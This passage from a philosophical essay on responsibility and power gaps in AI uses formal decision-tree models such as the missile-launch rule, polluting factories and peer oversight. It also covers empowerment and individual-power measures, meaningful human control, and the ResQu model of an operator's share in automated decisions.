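Maas held that the developers and deployers of a system can together have power over people even if no single programmer has much. In 1980 Dennis Thompson named a related difficulty about responsibility the *problem of many hands*: so many people contribute to an outcome that it is hard, even in principle, to identify who is morally responsible. *Responsibility Gaps* recounts the well-known case of a ferry that sank in the English Channel in March 1987, drowning nearly two hundred people. The official inquiry found that the company had been extremely sloppy about checks and management, but the courts couldn't identify anyone in the company or on the ship who was seriously enough at fault. Yet the people who ran the company could together have run it properly.

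*Uncovering the gap* (2025) argues that responsibility gaps in AI reduce to either this problem or the question of whether a group can itself be responsible. This may be too broad, because Matthias's argument would also apply to a machine that one person built and ran alone. But most AI systems have many makers, so whether a harm is a power gap depends on whether we consider what each maker could have done alone or what they could have done together.

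### The missile rule

Naumov and Tao (2025), in *Responsibility Gap in Collective Decision Making*, make this question precise by modelling a decision as a tree. At each branching point, one or more agents choose what to do, and every path ends in either Yes or No. An agent can be a person, an organisation or an AI system.

Their main example is the rule for launching American Minuteman II nuclear missiles. Only the President can authorise a launch. If she does, two officers must turn their keys at the same moment, and the keys are twelve feet apart, so neither officer can turn both. The tree has three endings:

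- The President withholds the order, and there is no launch.
- The President gives the order, but at least one officer leaves the key alone, and there is no launch.
- The President gives the order, both officers turn their keys, and the missiles launch.

An agent has a *winning strategy* for a result if she has a plan that guarantees it whatever everyone else does. One finds these strategies by working backwards from the endings. Write win(a, Yes) for the set of points from which agent a can guarantee Yes. Then:

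1. Every ending with the result Yes is in win(a, Yes).
2. A branching point is in win(a, Yes) if a has an action there that can lead only to points already in win(a, Yes).

The set win(a, No) works in the same way. For example, once the order arrives, an officer can guarantee that there is no launch by not turning her key. She can also guarantee this from the start, because nothing launches without an order. But she can't guarantee a launch at any point, because the other officer may refuse.

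Formally, an agent is counterfactually responsible for a result if, at some point on the path events actually took, she had a winning strategy for the opposite result. The uncle was responsible in this sense for the crash at the yellow light. After a launch, the President and both officers are responsible in the same sense, because each could have stopped it.

Naumov and Tao imagine that an enemy has attacked the United States with nuclear weapons and the President fails to order a retaliatory strike. She could not have guaranteed the strike, because one of the officers might have refused, and neither officer could have guaranteed it. Nobody is therefore responsible for the failure to launch, which makes this a responsibility gap in their sense, whether or not retaliation would have been right.

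### When somebody is always responsible

Naumov and Tao call an agent a *dictator* at a point in the tree if she can force either result from there. A procedure is an *elected dictatorship* if every path passes through a point where some agent is a dictator, though not necessarily the same agent on every path. They prove that, if everyone can see what has happened so far, every ending has a responsible agent exactly when the procedure is an elected dictatorship.

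A dictator on only some of the paths is not enough to prevent a responsibility gap. Suppose a Senate has only two members, who vote by paper ballot, and the Vice President breaks ties. If the senators disagree, the Vice President can choose either result and is responsible for it. If they agree, nobody is responsible. The Vice President does not vote, and neither senator could have forced the opposite result, because the other might have voted differently and produced a tie.

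One half of the theorem is easy to prove. If a path has a dictator on it, she could have secured the opposite of whatever happened, so she is responsible.

For the other half, suppose that every ending has a responsible agent but some path has no dictator. Since somebody is responsible for how that path ends, somebody could force a result at some branching point on it. Take the earliest such point and say that Ann can force Yes there. She can't also force No, or she would be a dictator. Nobody else can force No either, because Ann could prevent it. Now let Ann carry out her plan for Yes, and let the others act so that she never becomes able to force No. They can always do this because she can't force No at this point. The result is Yes, but nobody is responsible for it, because nobody could force anything before Ann's point and nobody could force No from there on. This contradicts the assumption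 that every ending has a responsible agent, so every path must have a dictator.

The missile rule fits this pattern. At the start, the President can force "no launch" but not "launch", and when she uses that power, nobody is responsible for the ending.

The theorem fails when there are three possible outcomes. Naumov and Tao describe a procedure in which one agent can rule out any particular outcome, and so is always responsible, although nobody can guarantee a particular outcome. They also prove a weaker result for agents who may have a strategy without knowing it.

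### Power in one direction

The theorem supports the symmetry claim when power means one agent's ability to secure either result alone. If nobody is counterfactually responsible for the outcome, then nobody had such power, or was a "dictator", at any point. But this follows from the easy half of the theorem, which is little more than the definition of responsibility. It also covers only this very demanding kind of power.

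Many people can ensure one outcome on their own but not its opposite. For example, a President can prevent a missile launch by withholding the order, because no officer can launch the missiles without her. If she withholds it, she brings about the result on her own, so there is no power gap. But nobody is counterfactually responsible for the result, so the symmetry claim fails in this case.

*Higher-Order Responsibility* (Jiang and Naumov, 2025) gives a case with a more obvious victim, in which two factories on a river have each stored 20 kilograms of a pollutant, and 15 kilograms will kill the fish. Factory A decides first and dumps its load. A is not counterfactually responsible, because it could not have guaranteed that the fish would live. Factory B might have dumped its load afterwards. B isn't responsible either, because it could no longer save the fish when it had to decide. But A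 dumped more than enough to kill the fish, and most people would blame it without hesitation. Under this definition, A is not responsible because B might have killed the fish anyway, which is a poor excuse.

Some logicians therefore use another definition, *seeing to it*. Mohsen and Naumov (2026), in *Peer Oversight in Collective Decision Making*, explain that when agents act in turn, an agent is responsible for seeing to a harm if her action removed the last chance of avoiding it. In this sense, Factory A is responsible for the death of the fish, and the President is responsible for there being no launch. If agents act in turn and a harm occurs that was not inevitable from the start, exactly one of them must have removed the last chance of avoiding it. This definition therefore leaves no gaps in such cases, and the symmetry claim does not apply.

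Removing the last chance of a bad result is a crude test of responsibility, though. Shi (2023), in *Responsibility in Extensive Form Games*, imagines a doctor who leaves a dangerously ill patient unattended for six days and gives a certain cure on the seventh. The treatment removes the last chance of a bad result, but the doctor hardly deserves praise for the recovery, because the patient might have died at any time that week. Shi therefore also requires that the agent could guarantee the result from the start and kept that ability throughout. The President meets this condition, but the doctor does not, because he gave up the guarantee when he left the patient waiting.

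### What people can do together

Now suppose the President gives the order, one officer turns the key and the other doesn't. Nobody is counterfactually responsible for the missiles staying in their silos. Neither officer could have launched them alone, but the two could have launched them together. The definition of a power gap includes what people can do with others, so this isn't a power gap either.

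A defender of the symmetry claim could count only what each person can do alone. The claim is then true by definition for counterfactual responsibility, but it is of little use. Few people could have ensured on their own that a badly run ferry company was run well, yet it would be strange to conclude that the company's safety was beyond human control.

A better reply for the defender is that a group may have power only in theory. In Jiang and Naumov's paper on gaps and diffusion, three friends enter a salsa competition that requires each team to send a woman and a man in costumes of the same colour to the opening ceremony. Each friend owns a red, a white and a blue costume, but they forget to coordinate, turn up in three different colours and are disqualified. Nobody is responsible, because none of them could have guaranteed a match alone, even though together they could have arranged one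 with a phone call.

If the three had never met and could not contact each other, some combination of costumes would still have satisfied the rules, but they could have found it only by luck. It seems wrong to call that a power. A group should count as able to do something only if its members had a realistic way of agreeing to do it. *From Verification to Causality-based Explications* (2021) describes a definition with a similar restriction, on which a group is responsible for an event only if it had the power to avoid it and was aware of that power.

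This restriction leaves only a little room for the symmetry claim. A developer and a deployer usually have a contract and often meet weekly, whereas the people whose clicks train a recommendation system mostly don't know who the others are. If a harm depended only on millions of such strangers, it might be a power gap even though a suitable combination of clicks would have prevented it. In practice, however, a company collects the clicks and can change how the system uses them.

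Groups can also produce results that none of their members wants. In another case from *Responsibility Gaps*, a committee of three at an employee-owned firm must decide whether to cut everyone's pay to finance safety measures. The cut goes ahead if a majority votes yes on each of three issues. Each member votes no on a different issue, so all three oppose the cut, but each issue passes by two votes to one. No member could have guaranteed a different result, because the other two might have outvoted her on every issue. But given how the others voted, any member could have stopped the cut by changing one vote, and all three could have stopped it by talking briefly before the meeting. We can therefore infer very little about how hard the result was to prevent from the fact that no one person was responsible for it.

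### Three factories and the price of closing the gap

If a gap comes from dividing control among several agents, an obvious remedy is to count their control together. Mohsen and Naumov show how this works with three factories and three lakes. Each factory must dump a load of pollutant in one of two lakes. The first can use Lake A or B, the second B or C, and the third C or A. If two loads go into the same lake, the fish there die, which is the harm to avoid.

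There are eight combinations of choices, and fish die in six of them. If the factories decide at the same time, none can guarantee that all the fish live, so nobody is responsible in any of the six. If they decide in turn, the third factory can sometimes save the fish. For example, if the first has used Lake A and the second Lake B, the third can use Lake C. If it uses Lake A instead, it is responsible for the deaths. But if the first has used Lake A and the second Lake C, the third can use only A or C, and fish will die either way.

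The result can change if companies control the factories, which still decide in turn. If Amber controls the first two factories and Green controls the third, the gap remains because Green can always spoil Amber's plans. But if Pink controls the first factory and Purple controls the last two, the gap disappears. If Pink uses Lake A, Purple can use B and C, and if Pink uses Lake B, Purple can use C and A. Purple can always save the fish, so it is responsible whenever they die.

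The middle columns of this table show what each agent could guarantee from the start, which one can work out from the rules.

| Who controls the factories | Who can guarantee that all the fish live | Who can guarantee that some fish die | Harmful combinations for which nobody is responsible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three owners, deciding at once | Nobody | Nobody | 6 of 6 |
| Three owners, deciding in turn | Nobody | The second owner, and the third | 4 of 6 |
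| Amber (first two) and Green (third) | Nobody | Amber, and Green | 4 of 6 |
| Pink (first) and Purple (last two) | Purple | Purple | None |

Amber's position is another counterexample to the symmetry claim. Amber can send both its loads into Lake B, which kills the fish there whatever Green does. If it does this, Amber has killed them on purpose and without help, but it is not counterfactually responsible, because Green could have killed some fish even if Amber had behaved perfectly.

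Closing the gap can concentrate power in one agent, as it does with Purple. Purple can always save the fish, and it can always kill them by sending both its loads into Lake C. It is a dictator in Naumov and Tao's sense, and Pink cannot guarantee anything. A government that wanted one company to be responsible for whatever an AI system does might let that company control the system's training, deployment and monitoring. The government would then know whom to hold responsible for an accident, but it would also have created the kind of superior power that worried Maas.

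Mohsen and Naumov also show that an agent can sometimes be held responsible without one agent having all the control. They expand the example to six factories, with four connected to each lake, and suppose that fish die only if all four factories connected to a lake dump into it. If one AI agent, Red, ran all six factories, it would be responsible for any deaths, but everything would depend on it. Suppose instead that three AI agents share the work, with Red choosing for the first and fourth factories, Amber for the second and fifth, and Green for the third and sixth. If fish die, at least two of the agents are responsible.

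After the first three factories have dumped their loads, there are two possible cases. If each lake has received one load, the fish are safe, because only two of the remaining factories can reach any given lake, so no lake can end up with four loads. Otherwise, one lake has received two loads, and only that lake is in danger. Two of the remaining factories can reach it, and different agents control them. Either agent could save the fish by using another lake.

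Mohsen and Naumov call this arrangement *peer oversight*. More exactly, a procedure has *k*-oversight if at least *k* agents are responsible for every harmful ending. They prove that if any division of control gives *k*-oversight, some division among only *k* agents does too, and they give an efficient algorithm for finding one. In the six-factory case, two agents are enough if one controls the first three factories and the other the rest. No division gives two-oversight with three factories.

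Under the arrangement with Red, Amber and Green, no agent can guarantee at the start that fish will die, because no agent controls every factory that can reach a given lake. An agent can still become a dictator later. If three loads are already in one lake and the last factory can reach it, whoever controls that factory decides whether the fish there live. But if the first three factories use three different lakes, the fish are safe and nobody is ever a dictator. Nobody is then responsible for the fish surviving. This doesn't contradict Naumov and Tao's theorem, which requires a responsible agent for good endings as well as bad ones. If we want someone to answer only for harm, it can be enough to give several agents the power to prevent it, without giving any of them the power to cause it alone.

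But the responsible agents in this example are AI systems, so the arrangement doesn't close the kind of responsibility gap Matthias described, in which no *human* is responsible. To close that gap, a human would have to hold one of the vetoes and be able to use it. The mathematics also assumes that each agent can see what the others have done. *Ethical issues in multi-agent AI systems for healthcare*, a review of recent writing on AI agents that share clinical work, gives reasons to doubt that this holds in hospitals. It identifies problems such as errors that spread between agents and are hard to trace, and clinicians who come to depend on the system. A doctor who approves whatever the agents agree on is unlikely to use her veto in time.

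### The dean who delegates

According to Naumov and Tao, university administrators like to avoid unpopular decisions by handing them to committees. In their example, a dean can say yes, say no or pass the question to three members of staff, who decide by majority on paper ballots. No committee member can guarantee either result, so none of them is responsible. But the dean was a dictator before she delegated, because she could have chosen either result herself. That makes her responsible for every result, including those the committee chooses.

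The case is similar if an AI system replaces the committee. A bank manager can approve a loan, refuse it or let the system decide. If she lets the system decide and it refuses, she is counterfactually responsible for the refusal, because she could have approved the loan herself. It doesn't matter that she couldn't predict the system's decision, just as it didn't matter that the dean couldn't predict the ballot.

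Matthias seems to reach the opposite verdict about the elevator, but that case differs from those of the dean and the bank manager, who each had an alternative that guaranteed the opposite result. Matthias suggests that the manufacturer may have had no safe system to sell, and an ordinary elevator can also keep an executive waiting. Someone who can only choose between two unreliable elevators has no winning strategy against long waits, so both accounts agree that she isn't responsible for the executive's wait.

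Matthias's view and counterfactual responsibility differ when there was a safe alternative. Matthias describes a lung-cancer machine whose designers made it very unlikely to miss a cancer, which also makes it raise more false alarms. These can cause patients great financial and emotional trouble. A clinic can guarantee that the machine never gives a false alarm by leaving it switched off, so if it uses the machine, it is counterfactually responsible for every false alarm. Matthias would blame no one for them as long as everybody knew the machine's limits beforehand. That seems fairer, because the clinic took a reasonable risk for its patients' sake, and counterfactual responsibility measures only whether it could have avoided the result.

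The verdict also depends on which result we ask about. The clinic can't guarantee that it will find a patient's cancer, with or without the machine, so it isn't counterfactually responsible if a cancer goes undetected. Matthias dismisses the suggestion that a human expert check each diagnosis, because if an expert were available nobody would need the machine. The clinic's tree therefore has no branch on which a competent human decides, whereas the dean has such a branch and chooses not to take it.

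People who use AI agents in 2026 can be in either position. Someone who has an agent answer her letters could answer them herself, so she is like the dean. She may have more power than the dean, because she can often stop the agent halfway, while the dean can't intervene once the committee is voting. Someone who relies on an agent for work that no human can do fast enough is more like the clinic. She can refuse to use the agent, but she can't do the job without it.

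Power over the committee's vote is divided among three people, but a single AI system that can say yes or no is a dictator once the manager has handed over the decision. By Naumov and Tao's definition, the system is then responsible too. If the manager had never had a choice, and no other human could have changed the result, the system would be the only responsible agent. Formally there would be no gap, but no human would be responsible and no human would have had power, which is the combination the symmetry claim predicts. However, such a case can arise only if no human could have refused to connect the system.

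### Responsibility for the gap

When nobody is responsible for a harm, somebody may still be responsible for that gap. Jiang and Naumov illustrate this with a conference. If a reviewer fails to review an assigned paper, the reviewer is responsible. If nobody was assigned the paper, there is a gap, and the chair who should have assigned it is *second-order* responsible. If the chair was ill and nobody had appointed a replacement, there is also a second-order gap, and one can look for somebody responsible at the third order.

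In the poisoned river case, factory A could have refrained from dumping its load. This wouldn't have guaranteed that the fish survived, but it would have guaranteed that factory B was responsible if they died. So A is second-order responsible for their deaths. Jiang and Naumov prove that if *n* agents each act once, in a fixed order, and the harm was avoidable, then at least one of them is responsible for it at some order no higher than *n*.

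The usual alternative is to hold a group responsible, normally the smallest group that could have prevented the harm. Suppose there are three factories on the river with 20 kilograms each. The first holds back, and then the second and third both dump their loads. The second and third could have saved the fish by agreeing not to dump, so they are the responsible group. Jiang and Naumov worry that each will then blame the other, in a "circle of blame". Higher-order responsibility picks out the second factory alone, because by holding back it would have left the third with sole responsibility. That gives a definite answer, but it's hard to see why the third factory should be left out when it dumped a lethal load of its own.

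Shi applies the idea to the case of Barry Beach, whom a Montana court sentenced in 1984 to a hundred years in prison for murdering a seventeen-year-old girl. Over the following decades the case became controversial, because there was little direct evidence and people doubted the interrogators' integrity. By 2014 Beach's lawyer had petitioned for clemency. The Governor supported it, but he could grant it only if a state board recommended it, and the board had made clear that it would refuse. In December a legislator introduced a bill that would let the Governor decide alone.

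Shi shows that when only the board and the Governor are involved, somebody is always responsible, either counterfactually or for seeing to the result. This is because when two agents act in turn and one can't guarantee a result, the other can guarantee the opposite. If the agent who removed the last chance of a different result could have guaranteed the result all along, that agent is responsible for seeing to it. If at some point that agent could not guarantee it, the other agent could have prevented it then, and is counterfactually responsible.

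This argument fails once the legislature is added. Suppose that the legislature had rejected the bill and the board had then refused the petition. Neither could have guaranteed Beach's release, because the Governor might have refused clemency. With the petition refused, the Governor would have had no say. The board also wouldn't have been responsible, in Shi's strict sense, for seeing to it that Beach stayed in prison, because at the outset the legislature could have taken away the board's veto. So nobody would have been responsible. But the legislature and the board would both have been second-order responsible, because the legislature could have avoided this gap by passing the bill, and the board could have avoided it by recommending clemency.

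In January 2015 the Montana House of Representatives approved the bill, and in November the Governor granted Beach clemency. The bill was meant to give the Governor a chance to free Beach, but it would also have closed the gap in the same way as Purple's takeover of two factories, by giving one agent the power to decide either way.

Adding higher-order responsibility doesn't fix the symmetry claim. If somebody is always responsible at some order, the claim again has no cases to apply to. People responsible at higher orders are responsible for the gap, meaning for how an institution divides its decisions, and may have had no power to prevent the harm themselves. The legislature could ensure that someone would be responsible for Beach's imprisonment, but passing the bill could not ensure his release, because the Governor might still have refused.

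That is useful for AI, where the problem is often how decisions are divided. *Delegated agency and moral responsibility in artificial intelligence* traces responsibility gaps to the way people structure delegation rather than to the complexity of the systems. People also choose the roles within an organisation that runs an autonomous system, and *Find the Gap* adds that the people in those roles are rarely accountable to those the system harms.

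Shi compares the designers of autonomous agents to the guardians of young children, who may bear a secondary responsibility when a child commits a crime. A designer who requires a human to approve an agent's most dangerous actions ensures that someone could have refused them, although that person may still approve an action that causes harm. A designer who could have included this step but left it out is responsible for the resulting responsibility gap. If she could also have kept the agent off the market, she had power over the harm as well.

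## Whether control means choosing each outcome or setting the odds

A designer who lets her system go on sale can usually still make it fail less often. She can save many people from harm this way, though she can't say which ones. Power gaps are rare if this counts as control, but there may be one for every error if control means being able to choose each outcome.

Matthias accepts that makers often know how frequently their machines go wrong. But he thinks such statistics don't determine who should answer for a particular error, such as the long wait on the 34th floor. He may well be right, but we can still use the statistics to work out who had power.

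### Three hundred failures

Suppose a clinic uses an AI system for repeat prescriptions. A doctor approves or rejects each request, and the system then renews or cancels the prescription. It carries out her instruction 97 per cent of the time. In the other 3 per cent it does the opposite, so some patients go without their medicine and others keep getting pills she wanted to stop.

Over 10,000 requests, we should expect about 300 failures. If the failures are independent, the total will almost always lie between 250 and 350. If the developer could halve the error rate with another month of testing, we should expect about 150 failures, and the total would almost always lie between 110 and 190. The two ranges don't overlap, so the developer can be practically certain that the month's work will prevent a lot of harm, even though it can't choose which patients to spare.

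Whether the extra testing would have helped Ruth, whose prescription was one of the 300 that went wrong, depends on where the errors come from. If testing removes half of the faults that cause them, about 150 of the 300 patients escape harm and nobody else is harmed instead, so Ruth has an even chance of escaping. If each error is random and independent of the others, about 295 of the 300 escape, but about 145 patients whose prescriptions had been handled correctly are now harmed. Either way, about 150 patients are harmed. The developer has reliable power over the total, but its power over Ruth's case depends on facts about the errors that perhaps nobody knows.

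A defender of the symmetry claim could insist that each failure is still a power gap, because nobody could guarantee a correct result for Ruth. She would then have to say that each of the 300 harms was beyond human power, although a month's work would have prevented half of them. These claims are consistent, just as a lottery company can't choose who wins but does decide how many prizes there are. But saying that each harm was beyond human power would mislead someone deciding whether to pay for the extra month.

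If control over the odds didn't count as power, power gaps would also be much too common. The clinic could have a clerk process the prescriptions, but clerks make mistakes too. Railways, vaccines and bridges all fail occasionally, and mostly people can only make the failures rarer. On that view, nobody would have power over most ordinary accidents, and AI would have changed very little.

A common reason for worrying about responsibility gaps also assumes that people control the odds. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci fear that if designers, operators and regulators can legitimately avoid blame, they will have less incentive to aim for a high level of safety. A weaker incentive matters only if these people can affect how safe the system is. Hindriks and Veluwenkamp likewise ask whether a machine's level of risk is morally acceptable, and there would be no point in asking this of people who couldn't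 change the risk.

None of this shows that the developer is to blame for what happened to Ruth. If it skipped the testing to save a trivial sum, it is to blame for running an excessive risk, whether or not testing would have caught the error in her case. If it did everything anyone could reasonably expect, probably nobody is to blame. But even then, the developer could have made the error less likely at an unreasonable cost, so Ruth's case was not wholly outside human control.

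### The user's power in bits

One can measure how much power the doctor has with a quantity from information theory called *empowerment*. Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013), in *Empowerment*, introduce the idea by asking whether it is better to own a corkscrew or not. Most people would say yes, even if they have no bottle to open, because it is good to have options. Empowerment measures a person's options by how much her actions can affect what she later observes:

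empowerment = the maximum, over all p(a), of I(S; A)

Here A is what she does, S is what she later observes, and p(a) is how often she chooses each action. The mutual information I(S; A) is how much observing S reduces uncertainty about A, measured in bits, where one bit is the uncertainty in the toss of a fair coin. Engineers call the maximum over p(a) the *channel capacity* and use it to measure how much information a noisy telephone line can carry. Empowerment uses the maximum because it concerns what a person could do rather than what she actually does. If chance plays no part, empowerment is the base-2 logarithm of the number of different results she can reach, so two results give one bit and eight give three.

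For the doctor, assuming that she sees what happens to each prescription, the calculation takes three steps. Write *e* for the error rate.

1. Mutual information is the uncertainty about the result minus the uncertainty that remains once we know her answer.
2. The remaining uncertainty is h(*e*) = −*e* log₂ *e* − (1 − *e*) log₂(1 − *e*), whichever answer she gave.
3. There are two possible results, so the uncertainty about the result is at most one bit. It reaches one bit if she says yes half the time. Her empowerment is therefore 1 − h(*e*).

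At an error rate of 3 per cent, h(*e*) is about 0.19, so the doctor has about 0.81 bits of empowerment out of a possible 1. At 50 per cent, h(*e*) is 1 and she has no empowerment, because each outcome is equally likely whatever she chooses.

She loses 19 per cent of a bit per request, even though only 3 per cent of the results are wrong, because she doesn't know which ones they are. To correct the errors in 10,000 results, she would need a list of the wrong ones, and even the most compact list would take about 1,900 bits, or 0.19 for each request.

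Suppose the developer's only choice is between the system with 3 per cent errors and the better one with 1.5 per cent. By the same formula, that choice gives it only about 0.002 of a bit of power over whether Ruth's prescription goes wrong. But it gives the developer almost exactly one bit, the most a choice between two options allows, over the total number of errors in 10,000 requests, because anyone who sees the total can tell which system the clinic was using.

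The measure counts influence over things that don't matter, which is a serious weakness. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig, 2026) describes a person with four possible goals and a robot that decides which of her controls work. In one arrangement, she can flip any one of seven switches, or none, at each of three steps. None of her goals depends on the switches, but her empowerment is 3 × log₂ 8 = 9 bits. In the other, the switches are dead and she can reach whichever goal she likes, but her empowerment is only about 3.7 bits. An assistant that tried to maximise her empowerment would choose the useless switches. Similarly, a user with dozens of settings for an AI agent's tone of voice could score highly and still be unable to stop the agent from emptying her bank account.

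### A system that does the opposite

Suppose the clinic's system *always* does the opposite of what the doctor tells it. The error rate is 100 per cent, h(*e*) is 0, and her empowerment is back to one bit. The formula is correct, because a doctor who knew about the reversal could get any result she wanted by giving the opposite answer, but one who didn't know would get the wrong result every time.

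Ruiz-Serra and colleagues prove something similar about a related measure, how much an observer could learn about a person's goal by watching what happens. In their example, a person has two possible goals and gets what she wants 90 per cent of the time. If someone rewires the controls so that pursuing either goal produces the other, an observer can still learn 0.9 bits, but the person never gets what she wants.

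They contrast such measures with one that Heitzig and Potham proposed, *individual power*. For each goal a person might have, it takes the probability that she would achieve the goal if she pursued it, adds these up and takes the logarithm. Heitzig and Potham also raise each probability to a power greater than 1, to favour goals that she can reach reliably. Without that refinement, the results for a doctor who trusts the system to obey her are:

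| Error rate | Expected failures in 10,000 requests | Empowerment, in bits | Individual power, in bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1.5% | 150 | 0.89 | 0.98 |
| 3% | 300 | 0.81 | 0.96 |
| 50% | 5,000 | 0 | 0 |
| 100% | 10,000 | 1 | minus infinity |

If the doctor finds out that the system reverses her answers, she will start saying yes when she means no. Her individual power then rises from minus infinity to 1, although the machine has not changed. Individual power depends on how a person would actually pursue her goals, and therefore on what she knows.

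Salge and colleagues show how to include ignorance in empowerment too. Suppose that half of all clinics have an obedient system and half have a reversed one. A doctor who knows which kind she has gets one bit of empowerment with either system. For a doctor who doesn't know, a yes is equally likely to lead to a renewal or a cancellation, so her empowerment is zero. Telling more situations apart never reduces average empowerment and often raises it.

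This also affects the example of the 300 failures. Perhaps the system obeys the doctor for most patients but always does the opposite for the 3 per cent whose records are in an old file format. If she can't see the format, the failures look random to her and she has 0.81 bits, rather than the one bit she would have if she could see it. The missing 0.19 bits are then due entirely to her not knowing which records are in the old format. A developer that discovered the cause could prevent all 300 failures and would know exactly which patients it was protecting.

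The line between setting the odds and choosing the outcomes moves as people learn more. Some errors may be due to chance, since language models usually pick their words partly at random. But many errors that look like chance probably have a cause nobody has found yet. In those cases, saying that no one could have chosen the outcome just means that no one knew enough to choose it.

The doctor is not to blame for what the reversed system does before anyone has noticed the reversal. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Conditions of Moral Responsibility* treats what a person must know to be responsible as a separate question from whether she had control. If there was nothing for the doctor to notice, and the developer and the clinic had taken reasonable care, nobody is to blame. She could still have got the right result for every patient by giving the opposite answer. If that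 was a real power, she had control without the knowledge that responsibility requires, and the symmetry claim fails here.

### Drawing straws

Naumov and Tao discuss a simpler case of the same problem. Alice holds a long straw and a short one so that Bob can't see which is which, and Bob takes either the left or the right one. In 2017, two candidates who had tied for a seat on Northumberland County Council in England drew straws to decide the winner.

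Suppose Bob needs the long straw, which is on the left, but takes the one on the right. He had a winning strategy, taking the left straw, so he is counterfactually responsible for losing. Naumov and Tao find this unacceptable because he didn't know which straw was long. They propose a stricter test, which also requires a person to know what her strategy is. Roughly, a single action must work in every situation she can't tell apart from the real one. "Take the left straw" fails if the long straw is on the right, so Bob has no such strategy. Alice has none either, because Bob may take either straw, so nobody is responsible for the result under the stricter test.

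If Bob's ability to take either straw counts as power, he could have brought about a different result, and the symmetry claim fails. If power also requires knowing a strategy, Bob had no power on his own. But Alice knew where the long straw was and could have told him, so together they could have chosen the winner. They didn't because drawing straws is meant to keep anyone from choosing. A developer that knows about a fault and a clinic that doesn't are in much the same position, except that nobody wants the developer to keep the fault secret.

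Naumov and Tao also consider what happens if Bob may withdraw and let Alice have the seat. He then knows how to lose, but still not how to win. If he draws and wins, he is responsible, because he could have withdrawn, but if he draws and loses, nobody is responsible. This weakens their theorem linking gap-free procedures to dictators. When people lack information, a procedure has no gaps only if, on every path, somebody can force either result and knows how to force at least one of them. Bob meets this condition and there is still a gap, so it isn't sufficient.

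A person can know a strategy without understanding everything that happens along the way. In Naumov and Tao's final definition, she can have a known strategy even if she will be confused part of the time, as long as whatever she does while confused leads to a point where she will know how to proceed. They have in mind cases such as a jury that a judge has told to ignore some of the evidence, but the idea also applies to training a neural network. Developers may have little idea what the network is learning, but they have a known strategy for keeping a dangerous system off the market if they know that a good test will follow and that they can cancel the release if the network fails. The difficulty of understanding the network removes this power only if it also makes the test unreliable.

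### Whether power requires knowledge

It would be odd to say that someone can open a locked safe if she doesn't know the combination, even though she can press any key and so could press the sequence that opens it. To this extent, the defender of the symmetry claim is right that power requires knowledge.

The doctor with the reversed system is better placed than the person at the safe, because she could discover the reversal with a single trial on an invented patient. If she could easily have run that trial before treating anyone, it seems fair to say she had the power to get the prescriptions right, even if she had no reason to run it and so isn't to blame.

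The caretaker who could have switched the elevators to a fixed schedule knew how to use the switch, and it would have worked whether or not anyone was waiting. She didn't know that there was any need to use it. Even by Naumov and Tao's stricter test, she had a strategy and knew what it was. The early cigarette companies also knew how to stop selling cigarettes. So requiring people to know *how* to prevent a harm isn't enough to defend the symmetry claim about blame. The claim holds in these cases only if not knowing *that* there is a harm to prevent also counts as a lack of power.

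It is better not to count it, because the remedies differ so much. The caretaker needed only a telephone call. The person at the safe needs the combination, and even that won't help if somebody has welded the door shut. If all three count as powerless, an accident investigator can't tell from this whether to recommend an alarm, more research or an off switch.

*What responsibility gaps are and what they should be* describes epistemic responsibility gaps, in which somebody is to blame but investigators have difficulty finding out who. Bob's case is different, although Naumov and Tao also call their stricter kind of responsibility "epistemic". They are referring to what the person knew when she acted, not what other people can discover afterwards.

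The same paper separates these gaps from *control misalignments*, which concern how control is distributed. Suppose the developer can change the clinic's system at any time, while the doctor, who knows the patients, can't see how the system used her answers. That looks like a control misalignment, even if nobody is ever harmed. But it isn't a power gap, because the developer, if anything, has too much control.

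### Tracking and tracing

Many writers respond to responsibility gaps by calling for *meaningful human control*. Baum and colleagues set out two conditions for it, which come from Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven:

- **Tracking:** the system's behaviour varies with the relevant reasons of the relevant people.
- **Tracing:** at least one person involved in designing or using the system understands what it can do and is in a suitable position to be morally responsible for it.

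Tracking resembles empowerment and, taken literally, has the same weakness. A system tracks a reason if it would have behaved differently had the reason been different. The reversed system passes this test, because it would have cancelled the prescription if the doctor had wanted to renew it. Tracking must therefore mean that the system responds in the right direction. The reversed system also fails on tracing, because nobody understood what it did with her answers. So meaningful human control includes knowledge, as Matthias's notion of control does.

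In discussing which reasons a system should track, Mecacci and Santoni de Sio distinguish *proximal* reasons, which are close to a particular action, from *distal* ones, such as plans and values. A self-driving car may brake for every pedestrian and still fail to follow the driver's plan to get home safely rather than quickly.

For AI agents, the distinction matters most when many small decisions add up. Baum and colleagues return to the research leader whose agent handles her correspondence. Over a week, the agent declines several meetings, each for a decent reason, such as the time being taken, the person being a stranger, or the topic being minor. But most of the people it turns down are students who want supervision, because students tend to ask at short notice. She cares a lot about mentoring and would be dismayed by the pattern, but she couldn't see it from any single refusal.

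The developer could halve the number of failed prescriptions but couldn't choose which ones failed. The research leader, by contrast, could have overruled any of the refusals, but she lost control of the pattern because she looked at them one at a time, if at all. She could regain it by reading a week's log or, better, by telling the agent beforehand to keep two hours a week free for students.

Like a control gap, a lack of meaningful human control can exist even when somebody is able to switch the system off. So if an official accident report concludes that nobody had meaningful control, its readers still don't know whether anyone could have prevented the accident.

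### The operator's share

A common way of trying to secure meaningful control is to have a human approve each decision. Douer and Meyer (2018), in *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*, measure how much such a person contributes. They define her causal responsibility as

H(Z | Y) / H(Z)

where Y is the machine's recommendation and Z is what finally happens. H(Z) is the uncertainty about what will happen, and H(Z | Y) is the uncertainty that remains once we know the recommendation. In their model, only the human can account for what remains. If she always follows the machine, her share is 0. If she ignores it completely, her share is 1.

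Suppose a machine recommends yes half the time and the operator follows its recommendation in 97 per cent of cases, overriding a yes as often as a no. H(Z) is 1 bit and H(Z | Y) is about 0.19 bits, so her share is 19 per cent. The calculation is the same as in the clinic example, but with the roles reversed, because there the doctor decided and the machine supplied the exceptions.

Douer and Meyer apply the measure to a weapon that classifies what it detects as targets or non-targets, with an operator who makes the final decision on whether to fire. They assume that she is perfectly rational, knows how accurate the machine is and wants the same things as its designers. If the machine is more than twice as good as she is at telling targets from non-targets, on a standard measure of sensitivity, her share falls below 20 per cent. If it is more than three times as good, her share is close to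 zero, because it is sensible for her to agree with the machine.

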